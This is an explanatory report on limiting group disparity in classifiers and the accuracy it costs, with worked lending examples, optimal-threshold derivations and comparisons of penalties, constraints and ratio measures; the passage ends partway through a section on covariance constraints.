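# Limiting a classifier's group disparity and what it costs in accuracy

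## What does it mean to hold a classifier's group disparity below a tolerance?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. Developers usually train one by searching for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases whose outcomes they know. Banks use classifiers to screen loan applications, employers use them to shortlist candidates, and many American judges see a computed risk score when they decide whom to detain before trial.

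A classifier trained only for accuracy can assign a label to different groups of people at very different rates, even when its inputs leave out race or sex. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending and does not take race as an input. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) recounts an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, which found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk.

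A developer can limit a classifier's group disparity by choosing a measure of the gap between groups and the largest acceptable gap (the tolerance, written δ), then training the most accurate classifier that stays within it. The meaning of this limit depends on how the developer measures the gap, how they incorporate the limit into training, and whether the tolerance is a difference or a ratio.

### From a score to a gap

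A lender might use a model to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, and approve everyone whose probability is above a cut-off. If a bad loan and a missed good customer count as equally serious mistakes, the best cut-off is one half, which means approving anyone who is more likely to repay than to default. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) starts from this classical result. The resulting classifier is the unconstrained classifier, since nothing limits its disparity.

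Suppose the applicants fall into two groups, A and B. An applicant's label is positive if they would repay. The invented counts below show what the unconstrained classifier does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay, and the lender approves | 510 | 280 |
| Would default | 400 | 600 |
| Would default, and the lender approves | 90 | 120 |
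| All approvals | 600 | 400 |

The base rate, the share of a group's applicants with a positive label, is 60% in A and 40% in B. The selection rate (SR), the share the lender approves, also happens to be 60% in A and 40% in B. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of would-be repayers who get the loan, is 85% in A (510 of 600) and 70% in B (280 of 400). The false positive rate (FPR), the share of would-be defaulters who get the loan, is 22.5% in A and 20% in B. The lender makes 420 mistakes on 2,000 applicants, so its accuracy is 79%.

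Each common measure of disparity compares one or two of these rates:

- Demographic parity gap = |SR(A) − SR(B)| = 20 points.
- Equal opportunity gap = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| = 15 points.
- Predictive equality gap = |FPR(A) − FPR(B)| = 2.5 points.
- Equalized odds gap = the larger of the equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps = 15 points.

The same lender looks nearly even-handed on one measure and badly uneven on another, so a tolerance means little without a named measure. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was the wrong target. They point out that a lender could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. Parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates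 differ. A lender that foresaw every default would approve 60% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 20 points, even though true and false positive rates would be the same for both groups. But this argument depends on the label being accurate. If the label records something like a past manager's opinion, equal opportunity, unlike demographic parity, treats any bias in that opinion as fact.

### The limit and what it does

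With a measure chosen, the problem is to find the classifier f that solves

minimise error(f) subject to |disparity(f)| ≤ δ.

Error is the share of applicants that f gets wrong. Zeng and colleagues define the optimal fair classifier in this way, and allow several measures at once by requiring the largest gap to be at most δ. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the same condition and calls a classifier that meets it δ-fair. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the tolerance to audits, and treats a gap as a violation only if it exceeds the tolerance.

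The limit applies to the absolute value of the disparity, so it is two-sided, and the lender cannot meet it by replacing a 20-point gap in favour of A with an equal gap in favour of B. Some limits are one-sided, as in the audit just mentioned, where the adverse direction is set in advance.

Suppose the limit applies to the demographic parity gap. Changing decisions for the applicants nearest the cut-off reduces accuracy the least. In this example, the 100 approved applicants nearest the cut-off in A are 50 people with a 60% chance of repaying and 50 with a 70% chance. The 100 rejected applicants nearest the cut-off in B are 50 people with a 40% chance and 50 with a 30% chance.

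At δ = 20 points or more, nothing happens. The unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, so it remains the best choice.

At δ = 10 points, the lender has to halve the gap. It approves the 50 applicants from B who have a 40% chance of repaying, which adds 20 good loans and 30 bad ones. It also turns down the 50 applicants from A who have a 60% chance of repaying, which loses 30 good loans and avoids 20 bad ones. Each change adds a net 10 mistakes, and the 20 extra mistakes among 2,000 applicants lower accuracy by one percentage point.

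At δ = 0, the lender must also flip the next 50 decisions in each group. These are clearer cases, and flipping them adds 40 more mistakes.

| Tolerance on the selection gap | Approvals in A | Approvals in B | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points or more | 600 | 400 | 79% | 15 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 points | 550 | 450 | 78% | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 76% | 4.6 points | 17.1 points |

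The lender now has two cut-offs, a higher one for A and a lower one for B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a single cut-off is optimal without a constraint, but that the optimum under exact parity in selection rates or in false positive rates generally needs a separate cut-off for each group. Limiting the disparity in one measure does not limit it in the others. As the last column of the table shows, closing the selection gap opened a wide gap in false positive rates, with 31% of B's would-be defaulters now getting loans against 14% of A's.

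The limit also puts no floor under quality. A lender that rejects everyone has selection, true positive and false positive rates of zero in both groups, and so no disparity on any of the four measures. A lender that approves everyone does equally well. In the example either policy is right about half of the applicants, which is no better than a coin. Hardt and colleagues note that such constant predictors always satisfy equalized odds, and that the task is therefore to find a good predictor among those that qualify. "Disparity below δ" is a useful commitment only when accuracy, or some other measure of benefit, is being maximised at the same time. (One can also turn the problem round, cap the loss of accuracy and minimise disparity.)

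### A limit or a penalty

Many developers do not impose a limit at all. They add the disparity to the quantity that training minimises, with a fixed weight λ:

minimise error(f) + λ × |disparity(f)|.

The penalised and constrained problems are closely related in theory. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) describes the penalised solutions as ranging from the unconstrained policy at λ = 0 to the exactly equal one as λ grows without bound. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a 2018 result of Menon and Williamson that, for limits on selection rates or true positive rates, some penalty weight makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one.

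A suitable weight λ is hard to find. In the lender's case, closing each of the first 10 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, and closing each of the last 10 lowers it by 0.2. Any λ below 0.1 leaves the gap at 20 points, any λ between 0.1 and 0.2 brings it to 10, and any λ above 0.2 brings it to zero. A lender who wants a 15-point gap cannot reliably get it by choosing λ, because at λ = 0.1 every gap from 10 to 20 points scores the same. With a 15-point limit, the lender would flip 50 decisions instead of 100 and keep 78.5% accuracy.

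Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in general because a penalty's weight sets the rate at which accuracy is traded for lower disparity, and so controls the level of disparity only indirectly. In non-convex problems, which include most neural networks, they add that the right weight may not exist. Their example is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. The solution is where sin x = ε. With a fixed penalty, we would minimise cos x + c sin x instead. The minimum is at π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 for every c above 1, which reduces sin x further than the limit requires. The two points tie at c = 1, so no c gives the solution.

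They also ran a small experiment in which the limit applied to the average predicted probability of one class rather than to a group gap. That average had to be at least 70%. Of 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A method that keeps adjusting the weight during training until the limit holds brought the average to 70% in 15 of 20 settings. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to 70%. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

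Heavy penalties can also turn a model into a constant classifier. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) predicted loan defaults by small businesses, with a tolerance of 0.01 on the gap in average predicted score between rural and other firms, and between new and older ones. The strongly penalised model met the limits in all 25 random splits of the data, but it did this by predicting the same class for every firm, which cut its AUC, a measure of how well scores rank positives above negatives, by about 45%. On two face-image tasks, penalised models met their limits at 50% to 55% accuracy, while networks with the limit built into their last layer reached 67% to 92%. On synthetic data, penalised models often broke the limit, in some cases by more than 15 times the tolerance. These limits apply to average scores, which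 are easier to handle mathematically than yes-or-no decisions, so the results are more useful for choosing between a limit and a penalty than for estimating the accuracy lost at a given selection gap.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability. Outsiders can check whether a classifier meets a stated tolerance, and they can see when a developer relaxes it. Lowering λ also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept that a penalty is the better tool when the aim is to discourage disparity and there is no clear threshold. That seems the right dividing line, since anyone who promises a particular maximum gap needs a limit, or must at least measure and report the gap that the penalty produced.

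### Differences and ratios

The measures so far subtract one group's rate from the other's, so they treat a 5-point gap the same whether the rates are high or low. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 75% of the other, the second group's approval rate is 94% of the first's. If it approves 10% and 5%, the second group's rate is only half the first's, and a 10-point tolerance would even let the lender reject everyone in the second group. Limits on the ratio between the rates account for this. One example is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a group whose selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's. For this report's example lender, the ratio is 0.67 without a limit and 0.82 with a 10-point tolerance on the difference.

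Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, argue that ratios should be the default. They define the ratio gap as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, which gives a simple identity:

ratio gap = difference ÷ larger rate.

Since no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. A ratio gap of at most 0.1 therefore guarantees a difference of at most 10 percentage points, but the ratio gap can be large even when the difference is small. For example, a crime-prediction model with false positive rates of 2% for black people and 1% for white people has a difference of one percentage point, but black people are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

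They also drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on the COMPAS data and on a set of political statements marked true or false. When the inputs left out the group and its close proxies, the differences in error rates were small even though nobody had tried to make the models fair, yet the gaps measured as ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. A limit on the difference can therefore rule out almost no models. The choice between difference and ratio matters much less when both rates fall in a narrow range well above zero, because a limit on one then converts into a limit on the other with little error.

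The case for ratios weakens when both rates are tiny. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, also prefers ratios, but concedes that negligible fluctuations can dominate them at very low rates, and so sets a minimum for the denominator. Ratios also depend on which outcome is counted. Approval rates of 10% and 5% have a ratio of 0.5, but the matching rejection rates, 90% and 95%, have a ratio of 0.95, even though the difference is 5 points in both cases. Anyone setting a ratio tolerance therefore has to specify the outcome as well as the number.

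Most research nonetheless states the tolerance as a difference, and habit seems to be a large part of the reason. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams why they had trained models with one form rather than the other, and all five said they had used differences because earlier papers did. Mathematical convenience is a weak reason to prefer differences for selection rates, because once the required ratio τ is fixed, the condition SR(B) ≥ τ × SR(A) is linear in the two rates, just as a limit on their difference is. The equivalence in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* also covers both forms.

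## How does the best achievable accuracy fall as the tolerance tightens?

Tightening the tolerance on the selection gap reduces accuracy only a little at first, then by more with each further step. This follows from the form of the most accurate classifier at each tolerance, which Zeng and colleagues derive for a decision-maker who knows every applicant's true probability of a positive label. Developers have to estimate those probabilities from data, so they will usually do somewhat worse.

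### The most accurate rule

Let η be an applicant's true probability of repaying, given their group and everything else the lender knows. Rejecting the applicant is a mistake with probability η, and approving them is a mistake with probability 1 − η. Approving instead of rejecting therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2η, which is negative whenever η is above one half. If f is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, then

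error(f) = average of η + average of f × (1 − 2η).

The signed selection gap, SR(A) − SR(B), has the same structure. If p_A and p_B are the two groups' shares of all applicants,

gap(f) = average of f × w, where w is 1/p_A for members of A and −1/p_B for members of B.

Zeng and colleagues write w as (2a − 1)/p_a, with a = 1 for the group with the higher selection rate here and a = 0 for the other. Both quantities are linear in the decisions, meaning that each applicant adds a contribution that doesn't depend on the decisions about other applicants.

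This makes the constrained problem easy. Put a price t on disparity and minimise error(f) + t × gap(f). The sum splits into a separate choice for each applicant, and the lender should approve whenever (1 − 2η) + t × w is negative. Rearranged, the rule is to approve when

η > 1/2 + t(2a − 1)/(2p_a).

The cut-off rises by t/(2p_A) in group A and falls by t/(2p_B) in group B. (The paper's corollary for demographic parity prints the shift without the 2, but its general theorem requires it.)

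Suppose a classifier has the lowest possible total of error plus t × gap, where t ≥ 0, and its gap is exactly the tolerance δ. Then no classifier within the tolerance makes fewer mistakes, because one that did would have a lower total. Zeng and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem that identifies the statistical test that detects the most real effects at a given rate of false alarms. In their use of the lemma, disparity takes the place of false alarms.

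The formula can also be read as a rule for choosing which decisions to change. Turning down an applicant from A adds 2η − 1 expected mistakes, and it narrows the gap by more if A is small, since one person is then a larger share of the group. The added error per unit of gap closed is therefore p_A(2η − 1) for turning down an applicant from A, and p_B(1 − 2η) for approving an extra applicant from B. To lose as little accuracy as possible, a lender starts with the changes that add the least error per unit, in whichever group they arise, and stops once the gap is down to δ. At that point the next change in either group would add the same error per unit, which is t.

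The same reasoning applies if a bad loan is worse than a missed customer. The unconstrained cut-off is then no longer one half, but the lender shifts it in the same way. The reasoning also extends to more than two groups. Under exact parity, each group has its own multiplier t_a and a cut-off of 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), and the multipliers sum to zero.

A lender who may not use group membership when deciding can still use it in training. The best cut-off is then 1/2 + t(q − p_A)/(2p_A p_B), where q is the probability that an applicant belongs to A given their other details. If those details carry no information about group, q = p_A and the cut-off is the ordinary one half. At a given tolerance, the group-blind lender can never be more accurate than a lender who sees the group, because the second lender could use any group-blind classifier too.

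### A worked example

In a simple example, a lender assesses applicants from two equally sized groups. True repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B, a gap of 0.25, and is right 71.25% of the time.

Since each group is half of the population, 2p_a = 1 and the constrained cut-offs are simply 1/2 + t and 1/2 − t. Each group is spread over a range of width 0.8, so moving a cut-off by t changes the decision for a share t/0.8 = 1.25t of that group. The gap shrinks by twice that amount:

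δ = 0.25 − 2.5t, or t = 0.4(0.25 − δ).

The applicants whose decisions change in A have probabilities between 1/2 and 1/2 + t. Reversing a decision at the old cut-off adds no expected mistakes, and reversing one at the new cut-off adds 2t, so the average is t. Multiplying by the share of people affected gives a loss of 1.25t². Group B loses the same amount by symmetry. In terms of the tolerance,

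accuracy cost = 0.2(0.25 − δ)².

| Tolerance δ | Price t | Cut-offs (A, B) | Selection rates (A, B) | Decisions changed in each group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0% | 71.25% |
| 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.55, 0.45 | 56.25%, 43.75% | 6.25% | 70.94% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.58, 0.42 | 52.5%, 47.5% | 10% | 70.45% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 50%, 50% | 12.5% | 70.00% |

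Full parity changes the decision for one person in eight, but accuracy falls by only 1.25 points because the people affected are almost as likely to default as to repay. Out of 1,000 applicants in A, 125 lose a loan they would otherwise have had, and their average chance of repaying is 55%. About 69 of them would have repaid and 56 would have defaulted. The lender used to be wrong about the 56 and is now wrong about the 69, which adds roughly 12.5 mistakes per 1,000 people.

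The loss in accuracy also depends on group sizes. Suppose A makes up 80% of applicants and B 20%, with the same spread of probabilities in each group as before. Full parity then requires cut-offs of 0.54 in A and 0.34 in B, which give both groups a selection rate of 57.5%. The cut-off moves four times as far in B as in A, and the lender changes 20% of decisions in B against 5% in A. The accuracy loss falls to 0.8 points, because changing a few decisions in a small group shifts its selection rate a lot but adds few mistakes to the total.

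### Why each further step costs more

In the worked example, reducing the gap from 25 points to 24 lowers accuracy by 0.002 points. Reducing it from one point to zero lowers accuracy by 0.098 points, about 49 times as much. The exact numbers depend on the example's evenly spread probabilities, but for any population the curve of lowest error against tolerance is convex, so each further one-point reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

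The lowest achievable error is a convex function of the tolerance, which we can prove by choosing randomly between two classifiers. Let f₁ be the best classifier at tolerance δ₁ and f₂ the best at δ₂. If we toss a fair coin for each applicant and apply f₁ on heads and f₂ on tails, each group's selection rate is halfway between its rates under the two classifiers, so the gap is at most the average of δ₁ and δ₂. The error is exactly the average of the two classifiers' errors. The best classifier at the midpoint tolerance does at least as well, so its error lies on or below the straight line joining the errors at δ₁ and δ₂. A weighted coin gives the same result at every other tolerance between δ₁ and δ₂.

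In the worked example, tossing a coin to choose between the unconstrained classifier and the exact-parity one produces a gap of 0.125 and an accuracy of 70.625%. The optimal rule at that tolerance reaches 70.94%. The mixture does worse because it sometimes reverses decisions about people with a 59% chance of repaying, while the optimal rule reverses only decisions about people whose chance is closest to 50%.

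Zeng and colleagues prove convexity through the slope of the curve instead. If t₁ and t₂ are the prices at a tighter tolerance δ₁ and a looser one δ₂, they show that

t₂(δ₂ − δ₁) ≤ extra error from tightening δ₂ to δ₁ ≤ t₁(δ₂ − δ₁).

In the example, tightening the tolerance from 0.125 to 0.05 must then lower accuracy by between 0.375 and 0.6 points, and the actual loss is 0.49. The bounds converge as the two tolerances get closer, so the slope of the curve at any tolerance is the value of t there. At δ = 0.125, where t is 0.05, closing one more point of the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.05 points. At δ = 0, t has doubled to 0.10.

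The accuracy lost per unit of tightening plays the same role as the penalty weight λ in the previous section. When probabilities are spread smoothly across the population, this rate is different at each tolerance below the starting gap, so the ties between different gaps that the lender faced in that section do not arise.

Because the accuracy loss is a convex function of how much of the gap is closed, some limits hold however the probabilities are distributed. Closing half of the gap never takes more than half of the full loss at parity, and closing 80% never takes more than 80%. A developer who has halved the gap and measured the loss should therefore expect to lose at least as much again by closing the rest. In the evenly spread example, closing half of the gap takes a quarter of the full loss, and closing four-fifths takes 64%. The lender in the previous section's table lost one point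 of accuracy closing the first half of its gap and two closing the second, so the first half took a third of the full loss.

How much accuracy falls when the tolerance first tightens depends on how many people have probabilities near the cut-off. If many applicants have about a 50% chance of repaying, the rate of loss starts at zero, because reversing the decision on one of them barely changes expected accuracy. If every approved applicant is very likely to repay and every rejected one is very likely to default, any reversal lowers expected accuracy noticeably, so the curve is steep from the start.

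### When the curve is jagged

The coin argument assumes that the lender may randomise. When probabilities vary smoothly, an ordinary yes-or-no rule is already optimal, because almost nobody sits exactly on the cut-off. Randomising matters when the inputs are coarse, such as age bands and job categories, so that many applicants share the same probability. Zeng and colleagues show that the best classifier must then randomise among the people exactly on the cut-off, approving just enough of them for the disparity to equal the tolerance.

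The lender in the previous section had blocks of 50 people with identical chances of repaying, each making up 5% of a group. If everyone in a block must receive the same decision, narrowing the gap with the least loss of accuracy allows only gaps of 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 points. To meet a tolerance of 12 points, the lender must therefore reduce the gap to 10, which gives an accuracy of 78%. With a lottery inside one block, the lender could stop at 12 and keep 78.2%. Without randomisation, the best achievable accuracy falls in steps, so a slightly tighter tolerance may leave it unchanged or lower it by a full step.

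In lending or bail, a lottery can give two people with identical files opposite decisions. Many institutions would accept a somewhat jagged curve to avoid that. Avoiding the lottery sacrifices little accuracy when each block is a small part of its group, but more when a classifier sorts people into only a handful of categories.

A limited choice of models can have a similar effect. For example, if a developer may use only linear models with a single shared cut-off, a mixture of two such models may not be available, so the lowest error achievable within that family may not be a convex function of the tolerance.

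The proof also requires the disparity measure to be linear in the decisions. The gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate all qualify, because the lender's decisions do not affect the denominators of these rates. The equalized odds gap also works, because the coin averages both of its parts at once. The proof fails for the share of approved applicants who repay. The denominator of that share is the number of approvals, which changes with the classifier, so mixing two classifiers does not simply average their values. The proof also fails for a curve plotted against the ratio of selection rates, even though a limit at any one fixed ratio is linear.

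### What base rates force

When base rates differ between groups, better prediction cannot eliminate the accuracy lost to demographic parity. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, credit Zhao and Gordon with establishing this trade-off. A version of Zhao and Gordon's lower bound takes a few steps to derive.

Consider a group with base rate b and selection rate s. Approved defaulters raise the selection rate above the base rate, and rejected repayers lower it. The difference s − b is therefore the share of the group in the first category minus the share in the second. The group's error is the sum of the two shares, so it is at least |s − b|. If the selection rates of A and B are within δ of each other, they cannot both be close to base rates that lie further apart, and

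error(A) + error(B) ≥ |b_A − b_B| − δ.

Zhao and Gordon showed that at δ = 0, the errors in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates. Chai and colleagues object that such analyses do not show how accuracy changes as the limit tightens. Keeping δ in the inequality partly answers this objection, but the bound is often far below the actual error. In the worked example, the bound on the two groups' total error under parity is 20 points, while the actual total is 60, because most of the lender's mistakes come from not knowing who will repay.

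Limiting disparity lowers accuracy substantially when prediction is very good. A lender that foresaw every default would start from the 20-point gap noted in the previous section, and to reach parity it would have to change the decision for 10% of each group. Each change would be a mistake, so accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%, eight times the uncertain lender's loss. This lender has no near coin-flip decisions to change first, so accuracy falls in a straight line, and closing half the gap causes exactly half the total loss. The well-informed lender is still far more accurate than the uncertain one at every tolerance, which is a reason not to judge a classifier by its accuracy loss alone.

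Error-rate measures behave differently. Unequal base rates do not by themselves force any mistakes, since perfect prediction already satisfies equalized odds, but imperfect lenders may still have to pay for equal error rates. In the worked example, the unconstrained classifier approves 78% of would-be repayers in A and 61% in B. Under an equal opportunity limit, the optimal cut-off from Zeng and colleagues is

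p_{a,1} / (2p_{a,1} − (2a − 1)t),

where p_{a,1} is the share of the whole population that belongs to group a and would repay. Closing the true positive gap completely puts the cut-offs at about 0.56 in A and 0.43 in B and lowers accuracy by about 0.56 points, less than half the cost of demographic parity. A selection gap of about 8 points remains. Full demographic parity, by contrast, overshoots on this measure, and the lender ends up approving 75% of would-be repayers in B against 67% in A.

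Demanding both kinds of equality is much more expensive. Chai and colleagues prove that when base rates differ, a classifier satisfying demographic parity and equalized odds together can be no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. A group's selection rate is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

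|b_A − b_B| × (TPR − FPR),

assuming that TPR is the larger. This can be zero only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the lender approves repayers and defaulters equally often and its decisions carry no information about who will repay. Accuracy in the worked example would fall to 50%, compared with 70% under demographic parity alone.

Relaxing only one of the two limits has a limited effect on the best achievable accuracy. If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) must each be the same in both groups, and selection rates may differ by at most 5 points, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 25 points. That caps accuracy at 62.5%, compared with 70.45% under the same selection tolerance and no limit on error-rate gaps. A developer who promises small gaps on several measures should therefore check how much accuracy the combination allows before considering the accuracy lost to each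 measure separately.

### Which rules lie on the curve

Decision-makers rarely care only about accuracy. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) replace it with a general payoff for each combination of decision and outcome, such as the profit on a good loan and the loss on a bad one. They also replace selection rates with a general benefit or harm to the people concerned. A decision rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule is better on payoff or fairness without being worse on the other. Wilms and Heitz find that every such rule ranks people within each group by their probability of a positive outcome and applies a group-specific threshold.

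The proof swaps decisions within a group. If a lender rejects someone in A and approves another member of A with a lower chance of repaying, swapping the two decisions raises the expected payoff without changing A's selection rate, so the original rule was not optimal. Repeating the swap until no such pair remains produces a threshold. The theorem describes deterministic rules, but the proof allows a partial decision for people exactly at the threshold, where a lottery is again used when many people have the same probability of repaying.

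Given the payoffs, the fairness measure and the group shares, the position of the curve depends only on how the probabilities are distributed within each group, not on the learning algorithm. The worked example used only these quantities. Wilms and Heitz point out that two one-dimensional distributions are much easier to estimate than a good prediction for every individual. An auditor could in principle use them to judge how far an existing classifier is from the best possible one. The distributions depend on the information available to the lender, so the limit is specific to that information and moves when it improves.

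Wilms and Heitz also compared their thresholds with an existing training method on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The method had no access to the group label. Even so, as it reduced the selection gap to 5 points, its decisions came to resemble those made with a lower cut-off for one group and a higher one for the other, although the cut-offs were not sharp. They describe this result as anecdotal, but one would expect it if the other inputs partly reveal the group and the method is searching for the best trade-off.

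When the fairness measure is the selection rate, the optimal rules always approve people above a threshold. The direction can reverse when the measure is the average benefit of a medical treatment that helps people who have a disease and equally harms those who do not. In the paper's synthetic population, most of the optimal curve then consists of rules that treat people in one group only if their probability of being ill is *below* a threshold.

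The thresholds they report show that as the tolerance tightens, the rule first treats everyone in the better-off group, including many healthy people whom treatment harms, which lowers the group's average benefit. With further tightening, it withholds treatment from those most likely to need it. The gap narrows because the better-off group becomes worse off. Few people would call such a rule fair, and its place on the optimal curve clearly does not justify it. This reversal can occur only when the effect of a positive decision changes from harm to benefit at a probability between zero and one, so it does not arise for limits on selection rates. The theorem covers one fairness score at a time and does not extend to equalized odds, for which Zeng and colleagues derive separate thresholds using two multipliers.

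Chai and colleagues try to find the best accuracy at each tolerance for a particular model, such as a given neural network, rather than for a population. Accuracy and the common measures of group disparity are simple functions of four numbers, the true positive and true negative rates in each group. They search for the four rates that give the highest accuracy within the tolerance, while requiring that neither overall accuracy nor either group's accuracy exceeds what ordinary training achieves. This search is a small convex problem that a computer can solve quickly.

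The search gives an upper bound on accuracy, so it can show that a target is out of reach but not that it is attainable. The bound can also be loose. In the worked example, a true positive rate of 67.7% and a true negative rate of 76.6% in group A, swapped in group B, would satisfy exact parity at the full 71.25% accuracy. These rates pass every test in the search, but no threshold on the actual probabilities produces them, and the highest accuracy any lender can achieve with exact parity is 70%.

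### The same shape in regression

A similar curve appears when a model predicts a quantity, such as income, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, pair the two groups' predictions by rank, for example matching the 10th percentile of one group with the 10th percentile of the other. The gap is the typical distance between paired predictions, and the tolerance ε is the largest gap allowed.

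For squared error and two groups, they find an exact solution. The best adjustment leaves the weighted average of the two groups' predictions unchanged at every rank and moves the groups towards each other. If D is the original root-mean-square gap and r₁ and r₂ are the group shares, their formulas imply

extra error = r₁r₂(D − ε)².

This is the same quadratic form as in the worked example, so closing half of the gap again adds a quarter of the error that closing all of it would add. Here the quadratic holds exactly for any distribution of predictions, whereas for classification it relied on the probabilities being evenly spread.

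The simulations match the formula closely. Wang and colleagues used 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 people. They fitted a model to one part of each dataset, learned the adjustment on another and measured the results on a third. Setting the tolerance to half of the original gap removed almost half of the gap on the unseen data, and error rose about a quarter as much as it did under full parity.

On income data from California, closing about half of the gap between white and non-white adults caused roughly 38% of the accuracy loss from closing it completely. Some of the excess over one quarter arises because the method reconstructs the adjusted predictions from estimated ranks, which loses a little accuracy, while the unadjusted model skips that step. Measured against the loosest setting that still includes the reconstruction, the share is about 31%. The data therefore support the general pattern,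 that early reductions in the gap lose less accuracy than later ones, better than they support the figure of one quarter.

Wang and colleagues also tested their adjustment on a simulated classification task with 4,000 people. Reducing the largest gap between the groups' scores by 35% lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%, and the tightest setting, which removed 83% of the gap, lowered it to 70.2%. Accuracy moved in steps as individual scores crossed the cut-off. These losses overstate what an optimal classifier would lose, because the adjustment minimises squared error in the scores and changes many scores far from the cut-off, which a lender who cares only about the selection gap could leave unchanged.

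## How do learning algorithms enforce the tolerance?

The cut-offs in the previous section are optimal for a lender who knows every applicant's true probability of repaying. A developer has only past cases and uses them to train a model, which means setting the adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters. The developer can impose the tolerance during training, or train for accuracy alone and then adjust the finished model's decisions. Imposing the tolerance during training is difficult because a small change to a model usually leaves its selection rates unchanged.

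### Why rates are hard to constrain

Suppose a classifier computes a score θ·x from an applicant's details x and approves anyone whose score is zero or more. Training normally adjusts θ in small steps. At each step, the algorithm calculates how the quantity being minimised would change if each parameter in θ moved slightly, then moves θ in a direction that reduces it. A selection rate usually gives no such direction because it is a step function of θ. A slight change in θ typically moves no applicant's score across zero, so the rate stays the same. When θ moves far enough for one applicant to cross, the rate in a group of 1,000 jumps by 0.1 percentage points. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) adds that the ratio of two selection rates is non-convex in θ, so an algorithm could settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

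The number of mistakes is a step function too. Developers avoid this problem by minimising a smooth loss, such as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. Suitably scaled, this loss is at least 1 for every mistake and never negative, so a low average loss guarantees few mistakes. A gap between groups is harder to replace with a smooth function because it is a difference between two rates. Keeping it small means bounding one group's rate from above and the other's from below, and then the reverse. Wu and colleagues tried a pair of such bounds in 2019. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) applied the pair to a small artificial dataset, with the same tolerance for both bounds. They found that no classifier satisfied both at any tolerance up to 1.13, although the gap itself cannot exceed 1.

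### Limiting the covariance

Zafar and colleagues replace the gap with a quantity that does have a slope. Let z be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of B, let z̄ be its average, and let d(x) be an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the approval side. They solve

minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c,

where L is the ordinary training loss and N the number of past cases. The middle expression is the covariance between group and distance. For a linear classifier they use the score θ·x as the distance, which makes the constraint linear in θ. The whole problem is then convex, and a standard solver finds its best solution. Group membership appears in the constraint but not in the score, so the lender needs to know it only for past applicants.

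*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) restates a result that the covariance equals the difference between the two groups' average scores, multiplied by a constant that depends only on group sizes. The selection gap depends instead on how many of each group's scores are above zero, so limiting the covariance doesn't necessarily limit the gap. An example with four applicants in each group is enough to show this.

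| | Scores in A | Scores in B | Average score (A, B) | Selection rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0, 0 | 75%, 25% |
| Every score raised by 2 | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2, 2 | 75%, 100% |
| Every score raised by 4 | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 7 | 4, 4 | 100%, 100% |

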